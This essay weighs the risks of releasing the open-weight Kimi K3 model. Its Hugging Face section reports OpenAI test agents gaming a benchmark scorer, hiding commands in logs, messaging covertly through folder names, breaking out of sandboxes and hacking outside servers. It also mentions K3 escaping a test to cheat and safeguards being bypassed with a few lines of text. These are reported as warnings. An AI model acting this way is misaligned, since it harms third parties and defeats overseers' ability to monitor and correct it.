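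Others pointed out that nobody may legally hand out copies of Photoshop, and that altering it is much harder than fine-tuning a model. One cited the GPL, a widely used open-source licence, which defines source code as the form people prefer for making changes. Model developers change a finished model by adjusting its weights, this commenter argued, so the weights might count as the source. Someone else replied that the preferred form would also include the training pipeline and the tests.

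Bedor discloses in a footnote that he uses "open source model" to mean an open-weights model. The difference hardly matters for the layer argument, because a company can build on weights without seeing the training data. It matters more when he tells Americans who dislike the political slant of a Chinese model to fix it themselves because "the models are open source!" A programmer can read source code line by line to find the offending part, which nobody can do with 2.8 trillion weights.

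The second complaint was that he had hardly discussed safety. adahn, a commenter, wrote that a provider can watch for misuse, withdraw access and keep the safeguards in place with a closed model, but not with an open one. marcus_holmes objected that the owners of closed models could do anything that a criminal could do with open weights, and that the public has no defence against them. adahn answered that there are far fewer such owners, in a handful of countries, and that governments can regulate them. marcus_holmes didn't trust the regulators either, and said that people in some parts of America can't drink the tap water.

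Bedor told his critics that he had tried to cover safety in his passages on backdoors and propaganda, but had kept it short because he was comparing open AI with closed AI and didn't "see a lot of daylight in safety concerns between the two". This is his weakest argument, because adahn's three items are all differences between the two, even though both kinds of model can help a criminal. Microsoft and the other signatories, who are on Bedor's side, also wrote that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Whether those differences lead to much harm is a separate question, and Astral Codex Ten, for one, was much less worried about hackers than about bioterrorists.

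Another commenter complained that "you can't stop it" is a lazy argument for "it isn't bad". Bedor replied that people who want to stop something should have some idea of how to do it. In summary, he said that open-source AI cannot be stopped and that attempts to stop it "will inevitably empower bad actors relative to good ones", meaning that criminals would keep tools that law-abiding companies gave up.

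Others in the thread cited the example of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had broken into that month. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with closed models, the safeguards hindered them, so they switched to GLM, a Chinese open-weight model, and were able to do the analysis.

The example supports Bedor's argument about banning models already in circulation, but it has less bearing on unreleased models. Criminals can keep a copy of K3's weights and ignore a law against using it, but they can't make a company publish its next model. The models may also still be harmful even if a ban would backfire, so someone could agree with Bedor's summary and still think that Moonshot should not have released K3.

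## Misuse of models that cannot be monitored or withdrawn

The safety case against releasing K3 concerns what a developer can still do after something goes wrong.

A criminal who wants a closed AI model's help to break into a hospital's network has to get past the model's refusals, its filters and the staff who monitor accounts. None of these barriers is reliable, but the provider can keep improving them. When someone finds a new way around the refusals, the provider can try to block it for every customer at once. If the model turns out to be far more dangerous than anyone thought, the provider can withdraw it.

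If the same man runs K3 on his own hardware, Moonshot can't see his requests and has no account to close. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) noted in its assessment of GLM-5.2 that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, no matter how well the safeguards resist ordinary attempts. Moonshot can release a safer version later, but the man has no reason to install it.

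A closed provider can therefore release a model on incomplete evidence and correct the mistake later, but the developer of an open-weight model can't, because released weights can't be taken back. A developer who waits can still release the weights later. The public evidence on K3 was incomplete in July. The one government assessment came out four days before the weights, covered only hacking and was labelled preliminary.

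K3's size weakens this case a little, because most criminals would have to use it through a host, which can monitor what they do. But some can rent servers and run K3 themselves, and a company that rents out servers normally knows who its customers are but not what they ask a model to do. Smaller models also need less hardware. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai has released the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, which has 320 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as K3.

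### Harm with the release minus harm without it

A criminal could therefore use K3 unobserved, but the damage the release does also depends on what he would have done without it. Its marginal risk is the harm that happens with the release minus the harm that would have happened anyway.

Take some invented numbers. Criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to break into small companies, and with the help of a newly released model 100 of them succeed. The marginal risk depends on what else the criminals had:

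| What attackers could use without the release | Break-ins without it | Break-ins with it | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model at all | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| An older open-weight model | 80 | 100 | 20 |
| A rival open-weight model, almost as good | 98 | 100 | 2 |

The new model and its scores on any hacking test are the same in every row. The effect of the release also depends on timing. If the criminals have only the older model, but a rival as good as the new one will come out a month later regardless, the release adds about a month's worth of the 20 extra break-ins, or fewer than two. The release can also reduce break-ins. If companies use the new model to repair their own software, and only 70 attempts succeed instead of 100, the release prevents ten of the 80 break-ins that the older model would have allowed.

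This way of counting is fair to any one developer, but it can hide a problem that many developers cause together. Suppose ten companies release models in turn, and each release adds five break-ins to the total. Each company can truthfully say that it made little difference, but together they have added 50 break-ins. A government setting policy for all open models should consider the combined increase.

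### Hacking

To extort money from a company, attackers have to get into its network, find a way from the first computer they breach to the valuable ones, take control of those, and collect the money without being caught by the police. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI tested K3 on the middle two steps.

One of the two tests in UK AISI / CAISI (2026) was ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, and measures how far the model gets in turning each one into a working attack. The worst outcome for the victim is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine. K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2, previously the open-weight model most capable of hacking, scored 24%. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*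 (Shen, 2026) reported that the leading American models averaged 76.2%. The American models achieved arbitrary code execution on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities, and K3 achieved it on none.

The other test, The Last Ones, is a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it six and seven times.

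UK AISI and CAISI concluded from that one success that K3 can autonomously attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. Real networks are harder to attack in some ways. The test network had no active defenders, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers had ensured that there was a way through.

However, the scores probably exaggerate the advantage a criminal would have had from using an American model. The testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to see the most that the models could do, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind of attack, so a criminal who downloaded it would not have needed to remove them.

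Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a second independent test, which the security firm ran on its own copy of the model. K3 was the first open-weight model to solve one of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios, on which every publicly evaluated model had scored zero at the end of 2025. It solved none of the firm's hardest tasks, which involve open-ended research on real targets. Irregular thought K3 trailed the best closed models more in reliably completing long operations than in knowledge. Open-weight models have improved since, and by late October GLM-5.3 had solved three of 13 such scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

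A ransomware attack on British schools in September suggests which parts of an attack a model helps with in practice. *3AM Hits European Schools*, Baciu's investigation for the security company Bitdefender, reports that when a command failed, the next attempt followed within 40 to 101 seconds, whether it changed one detail or rewrote the whole command. Moving on to a new task took minutes. Baciu interprets this as a person choosing each task and a language model doing the retrying. The intruder used these repeated attempts to link the separate networks of several schools, a job that fails if one detail is wrong.

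The attack used no new techniques, and the intruder relied mostly on tools that come with Windows. The model seems to have saved labour, so a criminal of ordinary skill could attack more victims, or harder ones. The intruder still had to break in, and a ransomware gang still has to persuade somebody to pay. Defenders also had a chance to notice the attack. Baciu points out that links between networks rarely change, so an alert for new ones takes little effort to run.

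Defenders can use the models too. In an early test on 26 known software flaws, K3 found 23, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's result at a fraction of the cost, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *China’s Kimi K3 fuels fears safety curbs are holding back US AI*. Since the flaws were already known, some may have been described in K3's training data. But if K3 is much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, as its failures on ExploitBench suggest, it helps software owners more than attackers, because owners only have to find a flaw and fix it.

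The benefit of open models to defenders must also be measured against that of closed models, which defenders could often use instead, but not always, as Hugging Face's staff found in July. *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed* (Wei, 2026) took their experience as evidence that closed models aren't inherently safer.

Most people who use these models are surely on the defenders' side, and this is the usual reply to the safety case. In hacking, that majority helps somewhat, because one person's repair to a widely used program can protect everyone who installs it. But some users may be slow to install it. A software company can set K3 to work on its code this week, whereas a school with one part-time technician may not apply the resulting patch for months. The UK AI Security Institute wrote in July, in a passage quoted by Import AI (2026), that defenders "have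 a short window to prepare" before current frontier abilities may become available without safeguards.

Astral Codex Ten argues for continuing to allow open models. It predicts that criminals will use them to do some billions of dollars of damage, and that everyone will then panic and ban them, long before the internet collapses. This may be right about the politics, but a ban after the first disaster would come too late to withdraw the model that caused it.

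### Fraud

Fraud needs much less from a model than hacking does. A language model can write to thousands of people in fluent Portuguese or Polish, pretend to be their bank, and keep up the conversation with anyone who answers. The fraudster still needs a list of people to write to and accounts they can pay into. He also has to move the money before a bank freezes it, and a model can't help much with that.

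K3 probably adds little to the risk of fraud, because much smaller and older open models, some of which run on a gaming PC, can already write a convincing fake letter from a bank. Fraud therefore sits near the bottom of the table. The most likely exception is long deception, such as a false romance that lasts for months, since K3 is good at extended tasks and could run many of these at once. There seems to be no public test of how well K3 can do this, so any estimate of the effect is a guess.

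Banks and email companies can use language models to spot scams, but they could do most of that with closed models. Open weights help mainly when a bank wants to keep its customers' data on its own servers.

### Biological weapons

A single successful biological attack could be far worse. The attacker needs to know what to make and how, obtain the materials, do the laboratory work and release the result. A language model helps most directly by providing knowledge and explaining why something went wrong. It can't supply the materials or the manual skill. Companies that make DNA to order can also refuse suspicious customers, although many people think their checks are too weak.

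No independent test of K3's biological abilities appears to be public. CAISI found that a different model, GLM-5.2, blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it was compared with, but this measures willingness to answer rather than skill.

*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* appeared on the forum LessWrong in 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and said it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic technical background make such weapons. The post estimates that letting anyone download a model that could definitely give that much help would cause about 100,000 additional deaths a year in expectation.

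The estimate is an expected value. In most years nobody would die, and the figure comes mainly from a small chance of a pandemic. The author assumes COVID-19 killed about 30 million people and guesses that open models at this level would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of exactly 0.1% gives 30 million × 0.001 = 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would take an increase of about 0.33%, or one extra pandemic of that size every 300 years. The author says the estimate is very uncertain but, as far as they know, similar to those of experts.

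It rests on several assumptions:

- At least a few people want to kill indiscriminately and are competent enough to try. The author regards their number as a major uncertainty, and worries that one well-publicised attack could inspire others, as mass shootings do.
- Closed models of the same ability have good safeguards, so that terrorists can't simply use those.
- No other open-weight model has already reached the level. If one has, the next release adds much less.

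On these assumptions, and at $1 million to $10 million per life, the author estimates the yearly damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion. To offset that, releasing the weights would need to raise economic output by about 0.1% to 1% compared with offering the same model only as a service. The author doubts that it would.

The author still wouldn't campaign against such a release, because they think AI has roughly a 30% chance of escaping human control and taking over. Open weights let researchers outside the big companies study how to prevent that, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. If those benefits reduce the chance of a takeover even slightly, they could save more lives than the bioweapons would take. The author wouldn't campaign for the release either, calling it "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain. Someone who thinks a takeover is very unlikely would see little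 benefit to offset the estimated deaths from bioweapons, and should treat those deaths as a strong argument against releasing the weights.

Commenters disputed the figures in both directions. One thought 0.1% was too low. Another pointed out that terrorists already have simpler ways to kill many people and hardly ever use them, which suggests that few are trying to maximise deaths. The author replied that a handful of slightly competent attempts would be enough to produce probabilities this small. A third commenter questioned the benefits, because safety researchers had rarely used the full-size weights of DeepSeek's models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If that is still true, researchers would lose little if developers opened their small models and kept the large ones closed.

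The Astral Codex Ten blogger is less worried, because he thinks most bioterrorists are "very bad at their job". In Wikipedia's list of attacks by people not working for a state, the median number of deaths is zero. He expects AI to make bioterrorists twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so he thinks a small attack will frighten governments into acting before a large one happens. He admits that attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there may be no small attack first.

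The reply that most users are defenders is much weaker for biological attacks than for hacking. A million honest biologists with K3 do not offset one terrorist with it, because a vaccine takes far longer to make and distribute than a software patch. Better checks on DNA orders would help more. According to the LessWrong post, such checks could remove most of the risk at K3's level of ability, though not once models can help design new pathogens.

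It is not known whether K3 has reached the level. In 2025 the author estimated a perhaps 35% chance that OpenAI's o3, used to its full potential, had reached the thresholds in companies' safety policies. K3 is much stronger in general, so its chance is presumably higher, but general ability is a poor substitute for testing whether it has reached them.

### Looking for K3 in real attacks

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a criminal or a government using K3 to do harm. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) mentions an August incident in which K3 cheated on a benchmark by escaping from a closed test environment to look up the answers online, but no criminal was involved.

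Many attacks now involve AI. *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) reports that security companies CrowdStrike and Kaspersky traced hackers with links to China who used two AI platforms, ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI. But investigators often can't identify the model behind an attack. In the British schools case, Baciu never got access to the attacker's machine and could not say which model was used or whether it ran there or on someone else's server.

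The lack of published cases of misuse is weak evidence that K3 is harmless. The provider of a closed model has logs of a criminal's activity and can publish a report, but a criminal who runs K3 himself has the only record on his own machine. Published cases would therefore tend to involve closed models even if most of the misuse involved open ones. The lack of cases does make it unlikely that K3 has caused a disaster on the scale some people feared in July, since investigators would have tried very hard to find the cause.

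### What Moonshot removed from K3.1 Pro

Moonshot has since accepted part of the critics' case. On 24 October it announced K3.1 Pro and said it had deliberately reduced the model's hacking ability before releasing the weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training.

Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model got steadily better at exploiting vulnerabilities as this extra training went on. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general data from an intermediate stage of training, and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. The company removed both and kept the general programming tasks. Maier says that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose, which seems too charitable because the reinforcement learning had included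 security tasks.

Moonshot measured the effect using recently disclosed vulnerabilities in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the release version solved 81.0%. K3 had solved 33.3%, as Constantin reports.

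The new training would have raised the score by 57 points, and the cuts removed fewer than ten of those. That may understate the effect of the cuts, because a score can't rise much further once a model solves nine tasks in ten, and the failure rate doubled. Moonshot described the result as a reduction, but the model it released is far better at this kind of hacking than K3.

In July, K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution on ExploitBench, but it did so on 33.3% of Moonshot's tasks. These results don't contradict each other, because ExploitBench's target, Chrome, is unusually well defended and Moonshot gave hints. K3's zero in July therefore reflects its performance against one difficult piece of software.

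Refusals add little protection against someone trying to bypass them. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but with up to 99.4% once its safeguards were bypassed. Removing such knowledge from the training data protects better, since the model can't reveal what it never learned. The LessWrong author, who recommends filtering out virology data, expects that determined people could train the knowledge back in, but guesses that filtering might cut the risk by a factor of two or three.

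Moonshot justified the release by saying that it does not want open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*). It said that K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, and that open models help organisations inspect old software that rarely gets a security review. The week before, China had proposed export controls on AI tools for generating malware, so Moonshot may also have had regulators in mind.

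By making the cuts, Moonshot conceded that some abilities are too dangerous to publish and that developers should deal with them before anyone can download the model. That is hard to reconcile with Bedor's remark that he saw little difference in safety between open and closed models. Z.ai seems to have reached a similar view to Moonshot's, since it delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 over the risk of cyberattacks.

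Moonshot did not concede that it should have kept K3.1 Pro closed. Its principle is permissive because it compares the model with the best closed ones, which most criminals can use only through an account and behind safeguards. Marginal risk depends on what they can get without those restrictions. Moonshot had a better defence in its own results, where DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, scored 85.7% on the same test. If that figure is right, criminals who wanted an open model already had a slightly better one for this kind of work. DeepSeek can make much the same argument about K3.1 Pro when it releases its next model.

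## Whether closed models are in safer hands

Many people who worry about releases like K3's would prefer the strongest models to stay with a few companies, which can monitor their customers and withdraw a model that proves dangerous. That only works if the companies can control their models, and OpenAI lost control of some of its own in July 2026, just before K3 came out.

### Amodei's essay and Sanfilippo's reply

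Anthropic did not sign the companies' open letter supporting open weights. Willison noted that it published a response three days later, *Our position on open-weights models*. In it, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied that the company had ever advocated a ban and wrote that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good".

Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build AI more powerful than America's and use it to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. Open weights have little to do with this. He says the most dangerous model might be one that a Chinese lab trains in secret and gives only to the army and the security services.

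His secondary concern is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will behave in ways nobody intended. He thinks open weights may increase these risks because developers can't control them after release. But he sees no point in forbidding American businesses to use them, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

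Amodei asks instead for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The tests would have to be global, and he thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons because it has as much to lose as anyone. He also objects to the open letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the claim is at least as likely to be false as true, and wants tests to settle the question.

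Amodei's essay proposes nothing like the "software jail" to which the Washington Examiner's *The real AI doomsday scenario?* claims he would send open-source models. But the tests he wants would affect closed and open-weight models differently. If a test shows that a model can help someone make a pathogen, the developer of a closed model can add filters and still sell it. The developer of an open-weight model has to remove the ability or keep the weights private. Astral Codex Ten reports that the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If so, the best open models may soon not be among the harmless ones that Amodei supports.

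Salvatore Sanfilippo, the Italian programmer who created the database Redis and writes as antirez, replied that open-weight models are the mildest of AI's serious risks. He thinks AI could conceivably cause human extinction, but he expects the first serious incident to happen inside a frontier lab, while staff are testing a new model or when someone with early access makes a mistake.

He also worries about theft. A closed model is only a few terabytes of data, so one employee with access and bad intentions could leak it. "The real risk is leaks, not releases", he writes, because developers test open models before releasing them, and similar closed models have by then been available for some time. He adds that if models become dangerous in fields such as biology, developers can leave parts of science out of the training data.

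Sanfilippo is right that a stolen frontier model would be more capable than any open one and would come without its provider's filters. But a thief has good reasons to keep the model to himself, whereas a release gives everyone access. The risk of theft is a reason for labs to improve their security, but it doesn't make a release any safer. Sanfilippo's confidence in testing is also a little too high in K3's case, given how little public testing there had been before its weights were released.

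Sanfilippo and Amodei agree about more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Sanfilippo doesn't think a company should decide alone whether its model is safe enough, and wants a joint international safety organisation that governments recognise. Amodei wants mandatory tests. They disagree mainly about China and about whether a few chief executives have any right to make such choices for everybody. Sanfilippo thinks they don't, and that this is the first thing to fix.

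### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident had already happened inside a lab when Sanfilippo wrote his reply. He called its consequences "a joke" but considered it a good example of how a serious incident might begin.

In July, OpenAI was testing several of its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. Each task went to an agent, a copy of a model that works by itself and can run programs. The agent had to break into a piece of software and bring back a "flag", a string of characters that proves it got in. OpenAI wanted to find the limit of the models' abilities, so it made them less likely to refuse and switched off the filters it applies to customers' use. Its models had never solved 198 of the tasks, some of which were impossible by mistake.

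Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without direct internet access, but could install software through a shared server called Artifactory, which was connected to the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the trouble to training runs in the spring. On 12 May an agent left a note on the server asking other agents for a missing file. Two weeks later an agent tricked the server into fetching a page from the internet. One of OpenAI's teams noticed some of this in late May, but the managers who later dealt with the problem didn't realise what it meant.

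On 4 July the agents used Artifactory so heavily that it crashed. OpenAI's security staff closed some of the holes and rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the agents' messages. The tests then resumed.

On 8 July an agent with an impossible task set up a new message board by creating folders on the server and using the folder names as messages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had joined the board by 13 July and had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at the safety group Redwood Research.

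Within hours, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so any of them could produce the correct flag without hacking anything. But they had read the benchmark's paper and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They spent the next few days looking for ways to fool it. Some tried to replace the target program with a weaker one. Others practised disguising commands in their own logs, or ended their runs early to learn something about the scorer that would help the other agents.

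The attack on Hugging Face, in which about 700 agents took part, grew out of this work. The agents were looking for information about the scorer on Hugging Face, which hosts datasets as well as models. On 10 July, one agent collected 14 Hugging Face access credentials that users had accidentally exposed online. The next day, agents used a malicious dataset and previously unknown flaws to make Hugging Face's servers run their commands. By 12 July, they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers.

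Some agents refused to take part, including one that described what the others were doing as "clearly unethical". Another hesitated because the attack was outside its task, until a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. It took this as authorisation and carried on.

OpenAI (2026) at first said that the models had broken in to get the test solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that most of the agents already had a way to produce the solutions and were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never built the check the agents were trying to defeat, so the attack would not have raised their scores. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) estimates that the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

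Hugging Face's monitoring, which also uses AI, caught the intrusion. The company removed the attackers, called the police, and announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the intruders reached some internal datasets and credentials, and that the company found no tampering with public models. OpenAI later said that its agents had also used accounts on four other services.

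OpenAI had still not noticed what its agents were doing. Between 13 and 19 July, they turned back to the company's own network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. A security alert on 19 July led staff to the agents. Staff linked them to Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI disclosed the link on 21 July.

### The models that would not read the logs

Hugging Face's staff wanted to use AI to read more than 17,000 recorded events and find out what the intruders had done. They first tried closed models, and *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* names Claude Opus and Claude Fable. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't distinguish investigating an attack from planning one. The staff then ran the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own hardware, so the logs and the stolen credentials in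 them never left the company. With it, they reconstructed the attack in hours rather than days.

*What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) concludes that a ban on Chinese models would have deprived an American company of the tool it used to defend itself. That is a good argument against such a ban, at least while no comparable American open-weight model exists. However, the job did not require a Chinese model, or even a particularly advanced one. GLM-5.2 worked well despite being months behind the best closed models.

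Closed providers can partly fix the problem by approving defenders in advance. By 28 July, OpenAI had added Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted security teams freer access to its models. But a company has to apply before an attack and still has to send its logs to someone else. Hugging Face advised others to have a capable model ready on their own machines. It added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

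### What kind of evidence the break-in is

The usual case for closed models relies on the provider's safeguards. In July, OpenAI had much weaker safeguards on its own tests than on its customers' use of its models. It had programs that checked models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI says the programs would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the software and instructions around a model in ChatGPT can make it more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same kind of test.

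These figures are OpenAI's own. The outside investigators spent six days at its offices and received about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The investigators' remit did not cover how effective the safeguards were. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it.

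The break-in was one of many reported cases of AI models misbehaving. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that a day earlier OpenAI had described another unreleased model that escaped from its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* says that METR had documented 44 cases of agents from major developers defying their users, escaping from tests or faking results.

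In one respect, though, the incident supports the case for closed models. When OpenAI understood what had happened, it deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted access to it. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. Moonshot could not deactivate, encrypt or restrict access to copies of K3 on other people's servers.

The incident is therefore good evidence against trusting a lab simply because its models are closed, but it provides little evidence about whether releasing weights is safe. No open-weight model took part in the attack, so it didn't show how much harm one would do in criminal hands. Developers of open models also have to train and test them privately before release, and K3 later escaped a test environment to cheat on a benchmark. Releasing the weights doesn't remove the risk of a model escaping during that private stage, and it allows thousands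 of other people to run groups of agents in sandboxes that may be less secure than OpenAI's.

Sanfilippo's prediction about the *first* serious incident is still persuasive, because the strongest model at any given time is nearly always inside a closed lab, where staff test it before they know what it can do. But this isn't enough to support his conclusion that open models are the mildest risk. The second or tenth incident could involve an open model and be much worse, especially if someone causes harm deliberately. In August, OpenAI warned that many other models, including open-source ones, would "soon reach comparable capabilities".

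### Six months of warning

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks the lag between closed and open models leaves enough time to deal with the danger that AI systems will escape human control and take over. At present, he says, nobody knows how to make a very powerful AI reliably want what people want, so the big companies don't have a solution that amateurs with open weights could ruin. If the companies do find one and only the open models are dangerous, he argues, the safe closed models will have about six months to warn people, prepare and work out a strategy, because the best open models are about that far behind. Even after that, the closed models should have the advantage.

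The same delay might help against criminals, because defenders can see from a closed model's hacking ability what an open one will be able to do later. How much it helps depends heavily on the length of the delay, and published estimates range from two months to ten.

Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) and the research group Epoch AI compared general ability using scores on combinations of many tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead looked at how long a task a model can complete. For hacking, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index from Epoch AI, while *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), used the institute's own tests. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* compared public tests with private ones, whose questions developers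 can't see.

| Source | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | K3, the day its weights came out | 95 days |
| Raschka | K3.1 Pro, the day its weights came out | 64 days |
| Raschka | K3.1 Pro, on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
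| Barry | Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |

Some of the differences come from the choice of day. Raschka counts back from the day a model's weights became public to the first closed model on sale that had scored as well. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November. The lag grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model, so by 3 December it had reached 93 days. Epoch AI averages over every day in its period, including the long waits between releases, so its figure is larger.

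The definition of catching up matters just as much. Test scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI counts an open model as level with a closed one unless the closed one is *significantly* better. If the open model has to score strictly higher, the lag grows from four months to six for the same models and data. Raschka's figure of 95 days for K3 falls between the "matter of weeks" that Fedasiuk announced in July and Mowshowitz's guess of at least four months, but the three may differ partly because they define catching up differently.

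Open models also lag further behind on some tasks than on others. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about IKEA furniture. For hacking, Barry's October estimate uses GLM-5.3 as the open model. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that AISI's lower figure of four months comes from its short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, released in June, equalled Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so open models seem to have been catching up at hacking.

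The difference between public and private tests is a bigger problem for supporters of open models. Developers can aim their training at a public test, deliberately or not, and Epoch AI suspects that open-model developers do this more aggressively. If so, the shorter estimates in the table understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. Even the longer estimates measure the lag only from the date a closed model goes on sale. Labs often have better models in private, so the lag behind the true frontier is longer still, by an amount that outsiders can't measure.

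### Mozilla's arithmetic

Mozilla converts an open model's lag in months into a difference in capability, which the lag alone doesn't show. It uses METR's "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person.

Mozilla estimates that the time horizon of the best closed models, meaning the length of the tasks they can handle, doubles every 5.5 months and that open models are 4.4 months behind. That lag is 0.8 of a doubling, so the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times (2^0.8) as long as the best open model can. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours, so an open model 4.4 months behind it would have one of about 6.9 hours.

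Mozilla summarises the result by saying that either kind of model will do for tasks under eight hours. This slightly overstates what the open models can do, because their horizon is under seven hours. A model also fails half the tasks at its horizon, so a business would be unlikely to say that it "does the job" there.

The same calculation works for hacking. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research in which the horizon doubled every 5.7 months and open models were about 5.7 months behind closed ones. That lag is about one doubling, so an open model could manage hacking tasks about half as long as the best closed model could.

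Mozilla also finds that the open models' horizon doubles faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, the open models would gain about 0.075 of a doubling each month and catch up in about eleven months, but there are good reasons to doubt this forecast. In June, Dborin extended a similar trend in *Prediction* and got a gap of zero on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days. Dborin had suspected that the gap would not close by then, because his average lag across 18 benchmarks was flat at just under five months.

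### Noticing, telling and acting

Open-weight models probably trail closed ones by six to seven months at hacking, on the best current estimate. If that holds, early 2027 is the earliest that open-weight models will match the agents that broke into Hugging Face, since most of those agents ran on a model that was better than anything on sale. That delay could provide useful warning if somebody notices the danger and tells the people who need to know early enough for them to act.

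OpenAI's staff did not understand what the agents had been doing until ten weeks after the first message appeared on the company's server. Those weeks did not reduce the six or seven months, because the main model was never on sale, but a delay that long after a public release would use up more than a third of that time.

A more capable model might also hide its behaviour better. One of the outside investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the break-in was a major warning shot "and might be the last one we get". Alexander expects an AI that plans a takeover to avoid alerting anyone until it is ready, so he wants people to prepare for that danger in advance. He is content to wait for visible harm before acting on criminal misuse. But his six months of warning about open models would not help if a closed model were the first to turn against people.

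OpenAI told the public quickly once it understood the problem, but it had little choice, because another company had already announced the attack and reported it to the police. The message boards from May, which had stayed inside OpenAI's systems, became public only in August. A lab can still keep its agents' misbehavior secret if it doesn't affect anyone else's computers, which is largely why METR wants outsiders to lead or review investigations of the worst cases.

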